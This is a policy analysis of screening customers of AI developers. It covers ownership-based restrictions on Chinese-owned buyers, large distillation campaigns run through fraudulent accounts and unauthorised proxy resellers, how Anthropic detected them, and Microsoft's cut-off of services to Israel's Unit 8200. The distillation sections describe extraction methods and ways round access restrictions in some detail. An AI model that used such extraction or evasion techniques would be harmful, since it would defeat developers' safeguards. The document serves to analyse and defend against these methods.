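Two screeners who apply a majority-ownership rule to the same share register can reach opposite answers. They may differ over how to count shares held through other companies, whether to add up the holdings of several restricted owners, and how to treat a stake of exactly half.

Suppose a restricted parent owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer. A screener who follows control down the chain treats both companies as restricted, because the parent owns most of the holding company and the holding company owns most of the customer. A screener who multiplies the shares gets 60% × 60% = 36%, which is under half, so the customer passes. Multiplication measures the parent's share of the customer's profits. Following the chain is the better way to determine who can give the customer orders, because a parent that controls the holding company can direct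 all of the holding company's votes in the customer.

Following the chain can also miss a majority interest. Suppose the restricted parent owns only 49% of the holding company, which owns 80% of the customer, and the parent owns the other 20% of the customer directly. The holding company is unrestricted, so its 80% isn't counted and the customer passes with 20%. Multiplying the stakes gives 0.49 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.592, so the restricted parent would receive 59% of the customer's profits. A careful screener does both calculations and looks more closely when they lead to different conclusions.

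If two restricted owners each hold 26% of a customer, neither has a majority, so a screener who checks them separately will clear the customer. Together, though, they hold 52%. Adding their stakes makes sense if the two would act together or if the same government could instruct both, but less sense if they are rivals who happen to be on the same list.

If a Chinese and a Malaysian company each own half of a joint venture, the venture is restricted under a "50% or more" rule but not under a "more than 50%" rule. Equal ventures are common because neither partner wants to be the junior one, so the wording matters in practice.

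An owner with 49% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board controls the company, but a majority-ownership rule will miss it. A screener therefore needs a separate test for control, which means reading shareholder agreements as well as the share register. Contracts can also give control without any shares. Chinese internet companies, for example, have long run some of their operating businesses through agreements with the registered owners.

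The US Treasury's 50% rule, the Commerce Department's suspended Affiliates Rule and Anthropic's policy handle these structures differently.

| Ownership of the customer | Treasury rule, and Affiliates Rule if it takes effect | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted parent owns 60% of a company that owns 60% | Covered | Covered if Anthropic follows the chain |
| Two restricted owners with 26% each | Covered, at 52% together | Covered if Anthropic adds the shares |
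| Restricted and unrestricted owners with 50% each | Covered | Outside the 50% test; the control wording may apply |
| Restricted owner with 49% and control of the board | Outside the 50% test; a warning sign | Outside the 50% test; the control wording applies |

Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to count indirect shares, so two of its entries depend on how the rule is applied in practice. Much also depends on its wording on control, because the 50% figure is only one example of an ownership structure that subjects a company to control from China. As a result, an applicant cannot always tell in advance whether it qualifies.

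Anthropic also had to decide how far up the chain of ownership to trace. Alibaba says in its lawsuit that major American institutions, including J.P. Morgan, Citigroup and BlackRock, dominate its shareholders. A screener who counted shares all the way to the top might conclude that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary is mostly American-owned. Anthropic avoids this by looking at where the owning companies are headquartered, which for Alibaba is Hangzhou. But a group could move its headquarters. If Chinese founders personally owned 80% of a company headquartered in Singapore, its subsidiaries would fall outside the 50% example, which mentions only companies as owners. To restrict them, Anthropic would have to argue that the founders' presence in China amounts to control from there.

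### The Treasury's rule and the Affiliates Rule

The older of the two government rules is the Treasury's. If people or companies on the Treasury's sanctions list together own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, Americans must treat that company as if it were on the list. The Treasury applies the 50% test at each link in a chain of ownership. If a chain has three links of exactly 50% each, the sanctions apply to the company at the bottom, even though the sanctioned person at the top has an economic interest of only 12.5% in it. The rule covers ownership, not control, but the Treasury's sanctions office advises caution with companies that a sanctioned person controls through a smaller stake.

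The US Commerce Department traditionally treated a subsidiary as a separate legal person and did not apply its parent's licence requirements to it unless the subsidiary was also listed. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it. In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule to end that. Any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed parties, singly or together, would take on its owners' licence requirements, and the strictest would apply where those requirements differed. The rule covers owners on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and part of the Treasury's sanctions list.

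The rule also shifts the risk of unknown ownership to the exporter. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must determine the size of the stake, and if it can't, it needs a licence or an exception. A significant minority stake, or directors in common with a listed company, is a red flag that calls for further checks. A seller that currently stops when the customer's name produces no match would have to investigate further.

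Even if it had been in force, the Affiliates Rule would not have stopped the Singapore sales. It does not extend the Section 1260H list to subsidiaries of listed companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and API access may not be an export. Commerce has gone further with computing power. Its November 2026 rule on data centres depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so renting large amounts of advanced computing to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could require a licence, while selling it API calls does not. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries because of diversion risk. It exempts some buyers whose ultimate parent is American, so ownership can count in a customer's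 favour.

### The suspension and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, Commerce suspended it for a year, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported ("US suspends 50% ownership look-through rule for a year; one Chinese entity removed from the Entity List"). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on that day BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

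BIS gave no reason for the extension in its notice, but the timing suggests it was tied to the US-China truce. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also linked the two. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months. The ministry had barred exports of dual-use goods to them in April 2025. It said the new suspension carried out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

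The rule on whether a Chinese subsidiary inherits its parent's restrictions now depends on a trade negotiation, which is a poor basis for a screening system. Exporters can't ignore the rule, because it returns in January unless Commerce acts again, but they also can't be sure that the version they prepare for will survive. BIS said that it had not considered the public comments on the rule for this extension but would do so in future rulemaking, so the threshold or the duty to investigate could change.

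### The cost of tracing owners

The companies covered by the rule are hard to count, because it exists to cover companies that are not named on any list. Private estimates in 2025 ran into the thousands. Official estimates of the time needed to comply cover only the forms, not the work of finding out who owns a customer. In its November notice, BIS estimated that an electronic licence application takes about half an hour and a listed party's request for removal or modification takes 15 hours.

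The number of owners to check can grow quickly. If a customer has three shareholders, each of those has three, and so on for four levels, the screener has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 names to check. But once the screener has established that unrestricted owners hold more than half of a company, the remaining shareholders can be skipped, because together they hold too little to trigger the rule. If each company in the chain has one majority owner, the 120 names become four. The hardest cases are those in which no company in the chain has a majority owner, or an owner is in a place that keeps its share register closed. Investment funds often present both problems.

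An AI developer can have a lawyer spend a few hours checking a customer that wants a large contract, but not every account opened with an email address and a payment card. A workable policy would trace ownership when spending, volume or the capability of the requested model passes a threshold, and treat smaller accounts as unchecked. A company distilling a model could stay below the threshold by splitting its use across many accounts, so the developer would still have to look for accounts that behave as a group.

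### Ownership as evidence of military use

Critics of this effort are right that ownership is a poor stand-in for military use. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary may want only a customer-service assistant. The clearest military users of American models, such as PLA Unit 96941, have no shareholders, and neither do the universities that worked with the Academy of Military Science.

An ownership test can also clear companies that need scrutiny. In October 2025, Commerce put Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, on the Entity List over American components found in drones flown by Iranian-backed groups. Caixin's report on the November 2025 suspension mentioned that BIS had since allowed Arrow to return to normal business. Whether or not the units did anything wrong, a test for Chinese parents would have passed them because Arrow is based in Colorado.

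These examples don't refute Anthropic's main argument, which is about what a parent company could be made to do, whatever its subsidiary does now. If Chinese authorities can order a company to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, a truthful statement of purpose from its Singapore office gives little protection. The argument is strongest for things that leave the developer's control, such as answers collected for distillation or software the subsidiary wrote with the model's help. It is weaker for continuing use, since the developer keeps the model and can close the account.

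OpenAI's position depends on noticing misuse in time. Its safeguards might catch a subsidiary that asked about radar jamming. They are less likely to catch one that used the model to write ordinary logistics software and passed it to a parent company with an army contract. No public evidence shows how often either happens. Refusing every Chinese-owned customer, however, would certainly lose business.

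The dispute is partly about aims. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models wherever they log in, because export controls remain the best tool for slowing China's progress in AI. Ownership is almost a direct test for that aim, since the question is whether the customer is a Chinese AI company. Anthropic's reasons include this aim, under distillation and competition, as well as the military one. A developer that cares only about military end use has a weaker case for refusing a Chinese food-delivery company's Singapore office, and should say which aim it is pursuing if it refuses.

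Ownership is more useful for deciding where to look for military end use than for deciding whom to refuse. When a subsidiary's own record is blank, the screener can check its Chinese parent's procurement notices, joint laboratories and published papers for evidence of work for the PLA. If they show such work, the developer has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to nationality. If they don't, the developer can sell the subsidiary older models, withhold the newest ones and check the account's use more often than it would for a Singaporean-owned company.

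## Resellers and proxy services: the accounts Anthropic found in 2026

The Singapore subsidiaries bought American AI under their own names, so the sellers could look up who owned them. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic announced that three other Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. This broke Anthropic's terms and its ban on Chinese-owned customers.

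MiniMax conducted over 13 million of the exchanges, about four fifths of the total, and Moonshot conducted over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, conducted a little over 150,000, or less than 1%. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot wanted those skills too, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide so it could use the grades as rewards in training its own model. It also asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks it wanted for teaching its models to avoid censored subjects.

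The 16 million exchanges were split very unevenly, so the total is a poor guide to what each company gained. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an outside estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the worked examples that DeepSeek used to refine its R1 model, which another estimate puts at 6.4 billion tokens, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger by "orders of magnitude". A third would actually be about 8 to 21 times larger. If exchanges were of average length for each company, DeepSeek's share was about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 set, and MiniMax's was at least 110 billion.

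### Why a reseller defeats identity and ownership checks

The three companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other American models without the developers' permission. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic did not say how many of those 20,000 accounts are included in its total of 24,000. If most are, the total mainly reflects the size of one reseller's business.

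A provider checks whoever opens an account. When a customer goes through a reseller, the name, address and payment card on the account belong to the reseller, or to an identity it has bought or made up. Even a thorough check of those details reveals nothing about the customer who wrote the request, because the provider traces the wrong company's owners and searches the restricted-party lists for the wrong name. The reseller may know its customers, but one that breaks the developer's terms has a strong reason not to disclose them.

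The reseller still has to pass the request to the model, so CNAS treats prompt content as the one kind of evidence that a proxy cannot conceal. However, the developer may not be able to connect a single prompt to a larger campaign. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would therefore also stop many honest customers. Instead, the developer has to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

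### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic wrote that it attributed each campaign to a particular company "with high confidence". It relied on IP addresses, request metadata (technical information sent with each prompt), signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases partner companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

Groups of DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and infrastructure, then found that the timing matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its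 traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The links to named staff are the strongest evidence, but by themselves they would show only that employees used Claude, as ByteDance's engineers did for their own work. The evidence of distillation comes from the prompts. In some, users asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Anthropic also gave the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning fully. That request looks harmless alone, but it became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. MiniMax's quick move to the new model is weaker evidence, because many honest customers also switch on release day.

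Repetition can also have innocent causes, as in Notre Dame's project on Java methods. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. She treats distillation as one of several forms of misuse that developers already monitor for, and sees a trade-off between detecting it and keeping access easy.

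After the February campaigns, Anthropic said it had built classifiers to detect suspicious traffic and tools to recognise coordinated activity across many accounts. It had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most. It was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for ordinary customers.

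Of the five checks, only the one on conduct after access worked. It worked late, after the companies had collected millions of answers.

### The Alibaba letter and OpenAI's memo

The February measures did not end the problem. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic wrote on 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

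In 45 days, one campaign exceeded the combined total of the earlier three. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, but the number of detected campaigns rises with better detection as well as with more distillation. The public case against Alibaba is weaker than the February one because Freifeld's report on the letter does not explain how Anthropic connected the accounts to the company. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users for suspected distillation the same month, which lends the accusation some support because OpenAI was monitoring its own platform.

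OpenAI sent a memo accusing DeepSeek to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's first disclosure. According to The News International, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes the memo's more specific allegations that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect model outputs automatically and got around OpenAI's access restrictions by using third-party routers that hid the source of their requests.

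According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI also reported that Chinese university laboratories, as well as AI companies, were using its models in ways that would help build competitors. A Western university considering a partnership with such a laboratory could ask which models the group uses and how it gets access to them.

### What the accused companies and Beijing replied

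DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. This leaves outsiders with only Anthropic's account of the traffic, though the companies' silence is not an admission.

In July, China's commerce ministry responded to American threats of sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In CSET's translation of the reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry complains that the distillation accusations "lack any actual evidence" and apply a double standard, because American companies have distilled Chinese models too. CSET points out that the ministry denies the distillation while also arguing that everyone does it.

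Critics in the West also point out that American developers trained their own models on material from the web, sometimes against its owners' wishes. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past access restrictions. That reply is good enough for screening, because a seller may reasonably refuse a customer that lies about who it is, whatever the seller's own record on copyright.

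### The agencies' advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They added StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the four that Anthropic had named. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies counted 18 American models among Moonshot's sources, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The six companies allegedly sent their requests through developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, services that combine many models, and unauthorised proxies.

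The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's part, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes this from direction. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against any measures that used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

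The agencies also recommended that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. A customer who receives a refusal can at least send documents and ask the provider to reconsider.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

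The agencies called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, but others doubt this. The two people familiar with Chinese developers who disputed Washington's view also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor, or even the main one. She noted that it supplies training data for one part of a longer process and cannot copy a whole model.

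No public measurement shows how much distillation has improved Chinese models. According to CNAS, a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but analysts have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models are strongest in technical subjects, perhaps because those subjects are easier to distil or because Chinese companies chose to use their limited computing power there. CNAS argues that capable firms would not invest so much in distillation if it did not help. That is a fair inference about what the firms expected to gain, but it does not show how much they gained.

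Reuters based its November story on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. They show distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and workers who prepare the material. Beijing encourages the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though its documents contain no instruction to distil American models. Some researchers have been open about their sources. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used those to train an Alibaba model further. The team warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

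At the July talks in Chengdu, American officials warned that some distillation might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments. American providers therefore can't count on Chinese regulators to enforce their terms.

### From model-building to military use

The companies in these disclosures were building commercial models. Anthropic published no evidence that any of Claude's answers had reached the PLA, but it argued that foreign AI companies "can then feed these unprotected capabilities" into military, intelligence and surveillance systems.

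Linking the accounts to a military use requires showing that a company trained a model on Claude's answers, that the armed forces adopted that model, and that what the model learned from Claude helped with the military task. Anthropic's evidence concerns the first step. For the second, Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation's finding of dozens of PLA procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS adds that PLA Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the third step, although papers by military researchers describe training small models on the outputs of American models.

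The evidence of military use is strongest for DeepSeek, which accounted for the smallest share of the extraction Anthropic found, under 1% of the February exchanges. OpenAI and the US agencies also accuse it of distilling other American models. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, and Just Security cites no PLA contract for it, but the PLA could use its open-weight models without one. A provider that wants to avoid supplying a military customer would have reason to refuse DeepSeek even if it had never distilled anything.

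The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI. As of June 2026, it had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, although a committee of US agencies had judged the company a national security risk. A provider checking the list would not have found DeepSeek, and Zhipu allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus despite being listed.

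### Authorised resellers and illicit ones

Many legitimate businesses also give users access to developers' models. Cloud companies sell Claude and GPT with the developers' agreement. Routing services such as OpenRouter let a programmer reach many companies' models through one connection, which saves work and provides a backup when one model is down. The unauthorised proxies, which Chinese users call transfer stations, mostly serve people who want blocked American models for coding or translation. The table draws on CNAS's comparison.

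| Channel | Developer's agreement | Who can identify the end customer | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Yes | The cloud company | Little or nothing |
| Commercial routing service | Usually no formal relationship | The routing service | The prompts, often under the service's own credentials |
| Routing software that customers run themselves | Not a reseller | Only the customer | The customer's account, with part of its traffic |
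| Unauthorised proxy | No | The proxy, if anyone | The prompts, under false accounts |

Authorised sellers can also prevent a developer from seeing how customers use its models. Amazon Web Services promises customers that it does not share their inputs or the models' outputs with model providers. Companies with confidential data value that promise, but it means Anthropic may be unable to look for distillation in requests to Claude on Amazon's platform. Amazon could check for it, though its business depends less than Anthropic's on keeping any one model ahead. CNAS notes that the big cloud companies also sell open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

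Routing services have even less reason to investigate, because they earn more when they process more requests. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but the customer decides whether to turn it on. CNAS found that CloseAI, an unauthorised proxy that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists the cost of banned accounts among its operating expenses, which it can pass on to customers.

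### What contracts with resellers could require

A contract can stop an authorised reseller from becoming an easier way to get access, though it does nothing against a proxy that got its accounts by fraud. OpenAI's new approval requirement lets it set such terms. Whether the law should impose duties on resellers is a question for the US know-your-customer proposals, but a developer can ask resellers for several things without waiting for Congress.

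The most useful contract term would require the reseller to name its end customers. For each customer above a spending threshold, the reseller could verify the customer's identity, ultimate owner and military ties, and report them to the developer. Resellers will resist handing over their customer lists, because the developer could then sell to those customers directly. As a compromise, the reseller could attach a permanent code to each customer's requests and reveal the name only when the developer reports a suspicious pattern. The code would let the developer examine one customer's traffic, which it can't do when thousands of customers share one set of credentials.

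The contract could also require every end customer to accept the developer's limits on region, ownership, distillation and military use. Any customer that resells access would need approval and would have to impose the same limits on its own customers. Otherwise, an honest reseller might unknowingly supply a dishonest one. These terms would give the reseller clear grounds to close an account, but someone would still have to detect the breach.

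Audits would help with that. An auditor could pick customers at random, confirm that they exist, and compare their traffic with their stated business. If a cloud partner has promised its customers privacy, the developer could accept an independent auditor who reads the records and reports only the results. The audit should include customers that the reseller has already cleared, because any it cleared by mistake will be among them.

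Finally, the developer needs the right to have a single customer suspended within hours, and to end the reseller's access if the reseller refuses. Without a code for each customer, the developer would have to choose between leaving a distiller connected and disconnecting all of the reseller's customers. Even with these codes, it will hesitate to cut off a cloud company that brings in a large share of its revenue. The developer might actually use a smaller penalty, such as withholding the newest models until the reseller fixes its checks.

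### Sharing indicators between companies

When a company spreads its requests across Claude, GPT and Gemini, each developer sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and its partners' observations helped it identify who was behind the campaigns. CNAS recommends faster and more regular sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety and security. As of June 2026, xAI was not a member, and CNAS wanted to bring in the American routing services too.

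Companies can compare some evidence without showing each other their customers' prompts, by exchanging hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and the same text always produces the same code. If two developers find matching hashes, they have received the same prompt, and many matches would suggest a campaign. Technology companies already use this method to recognise terrorist material.

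American law makes firms cautious about sharing information with competitors. They worry about antitrust suits, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. The act allows disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, but how it applies to industry-wide sharing is unsettled. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashes, but not personal information about legitimate users.

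Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. One developer's false alarm could shut a customer out of every major model on the same day, so a company that receives an indicator should review the account rather than close it automatically.

These signals are also much better at detecting distillation than military use. A PLA programmer who buys access through a proxy to fix ordinary code sends a modest number of varied requests, like the proxy's other customers. A distillation classifier would not flag that programmer, and only the proxy would be in a position to know who the customer was.

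## A foreign military as a direct customer: Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Israel's Ministry of Defense bought software, cloud storage and AI services from Microsoft under its own name, without a reseller or overseas subsidiary, so Microsoft knew that its customer was a military and who controlled it. US export law required little more, because Israel is not one of the seven countries that the military end-use rule covers. But Microsoft said it did not know what one Israeli intelligence unit was storing on its servers.

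### From the first reports to the cut-off

In January 2025 the Guardian and other outlets reported that the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza. The Associated Press (AP) followed in February with an investigation, published in the Irish Examiner as *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, which found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology "skyrocketed" after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The army used AI to search intercepted communications for suspicious speech and to learn its enemies' movements. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud platform. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) recalled that AP had found a nearly 200-fold rise in the military's use of commercial AI. That figure measures usage, perhaps from a low starting point,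 and does not show what the military did with the models' answers. The war had also strained the military's own servers, according to Fortune (2025), which carried the same investigation.

Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 May that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that Microsoft's technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. The findings were based on documents and interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft confirmed that it sold the ministry Azure and AI services, including translation. It had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages after 7 October, granting some requests and refusing others.

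On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. They reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a segregated part of Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Before the project, the unit had room to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Afterwards it could record nearly everyone and go back to the calls of anyone who later became of interest.

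Three anonymous Unit 8200 sources told the reporters that the recordings had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several also said the system had prevented attacks on Israelis. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or had ever done so.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled services to a unit in Israel's defense ministry, including some cloud storage and AI. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. This evidence is difficult to reconcile with the military's denial.

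### What the reviews could see

Microsoft did not open the ministry's files in either review. Smith says that the second review used financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages, and that Microsoft's privacy commitments ruled out reading a customer's content. There are good reasons for those commitments. If a cloud company searched a customer's files whenever a newspaper accused the customer of something, hospitals and banks would have to worry that their files could be searched too.

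Business records can show how much storage a subscription used, in which data centre, and which AI services it called, but not what the storage held. According to the leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data was stored in the Netherlands by July 2025. The reporters equated this with about 200 million hours of audio, which assumes that all of it was audio stored at roughly 128 kilobits per second, a rate more usual for music than for phone calls. The same volume could hold many more hours of compressed speech or far fewer of drone video. Some of the data may also have belonged to other military units.

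The emails and messages could fill part of this gap, because some Microsoft staff knew more than the invoices showed. According to The Guardian's *A million calls an hour*, Sariel spoke to Nadella only of "sensitive workloads", but company documents suggest that engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some staff in Israel, including former members of the unit, appear to have known what the unit hoped to do. Microsoft denies knowing of any surveillance of civilians. It says its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes of the meeting.

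Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". In doing so, he acknowledged that Microsoft relied on other people to check what its customer used its services for. Some were Israeli intelligence officers, whom Microsoft's lawyers had no way to interview.

Reading the files might not have helped by the time Microsoft announced its second review, nine days after the Guardian's story. The unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the story, according to extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published from the newspaper's follow-up report.

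### Why the second review found what the first had missed

In its May review, Microsoft looked for signs that its products had been used to target or harm people, or that the ministry had broken its terms, and an invoice for storage would not prove either. In August it had a narrower allegation, about one unit, one kind of data and one country, which it could compare with its own accounts. Microsoft said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations".

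In May, Microsoft also said it could not see software on the ministry's own machines or government cloud systems run by other companies. Microsoft's own records included the storage in the Netherlands throughout, so these limits do not explain why it missed the problem.

A more troubling explanation is that some employees did not tell the first review what they knew. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft worried that staff at its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters. Their sources say the inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military after 7 October. Some of the people managing the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists. A review based on interviews is least reliable when the employees who know most sympathise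 with the customer.

Microsoft was also under more pressure by August. Sixty investors holding $80 million in shares had written in July to demand a review of how it monitored customers who misuse AI, and employees were protesting at its headquarters. Outsiders can't tell how much this pressure mattered compared with the new information.

Microsoft has never explicitly said that it proved a breach. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The summary does not report that the ministry did so, and the services stayed off. Microsoft therefore acted on partial evidence and left it to the customer to respond, which may be the most a vendor can do if it won't read the customer's files.

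### Should a vendor be able to cut off an allied army?

Human rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. In Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), the organisation joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in calling on Microsoft to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. Amnesty also wanted Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. The underlying argument is that a company's terms are worthless if they bind small customers and exempt armies. Smith said Microsoft applied its ban on mass surveillance "in every country around the world", and by that principle an alliance with Washington does not exempt a customer.

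Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, gives a further reason in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025). Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and an intelligence service that has just failed to prevent an attack has a strong incentive to collect more. Berger argues that the company supplying the infrastructure may therefore be the only outsider able to stop an abusive programme. But Berger is uneasy about where that power ends, and asks whether Microsoft should also withdraw Word and Windows if it objects to the surveillance itself. Berger wants published policies that answer such questions in advance, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say.

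Many Israelis saw the cut-off as a warning about dependence. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* argues that a foreign compliance team could disable battlefield maps or air-raid alerts in the middle of a war. It calls for Israeli control of the systems or "ironclad contractual guarantees". Ynetnews' *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* raised the concern that other companies would follow. The worry about sudden cut-offs is reasonable and applies to any ally that rents its computing. But Microsoft withdrew only selected storage and AI services from one unit, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and other sales to the ministry.

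The damage seems to have been small. Military officials said that Unit 8200 had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. An Israeli security official told AP that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials have an interest in playing down a loss, but the early removal of the data supports their account.

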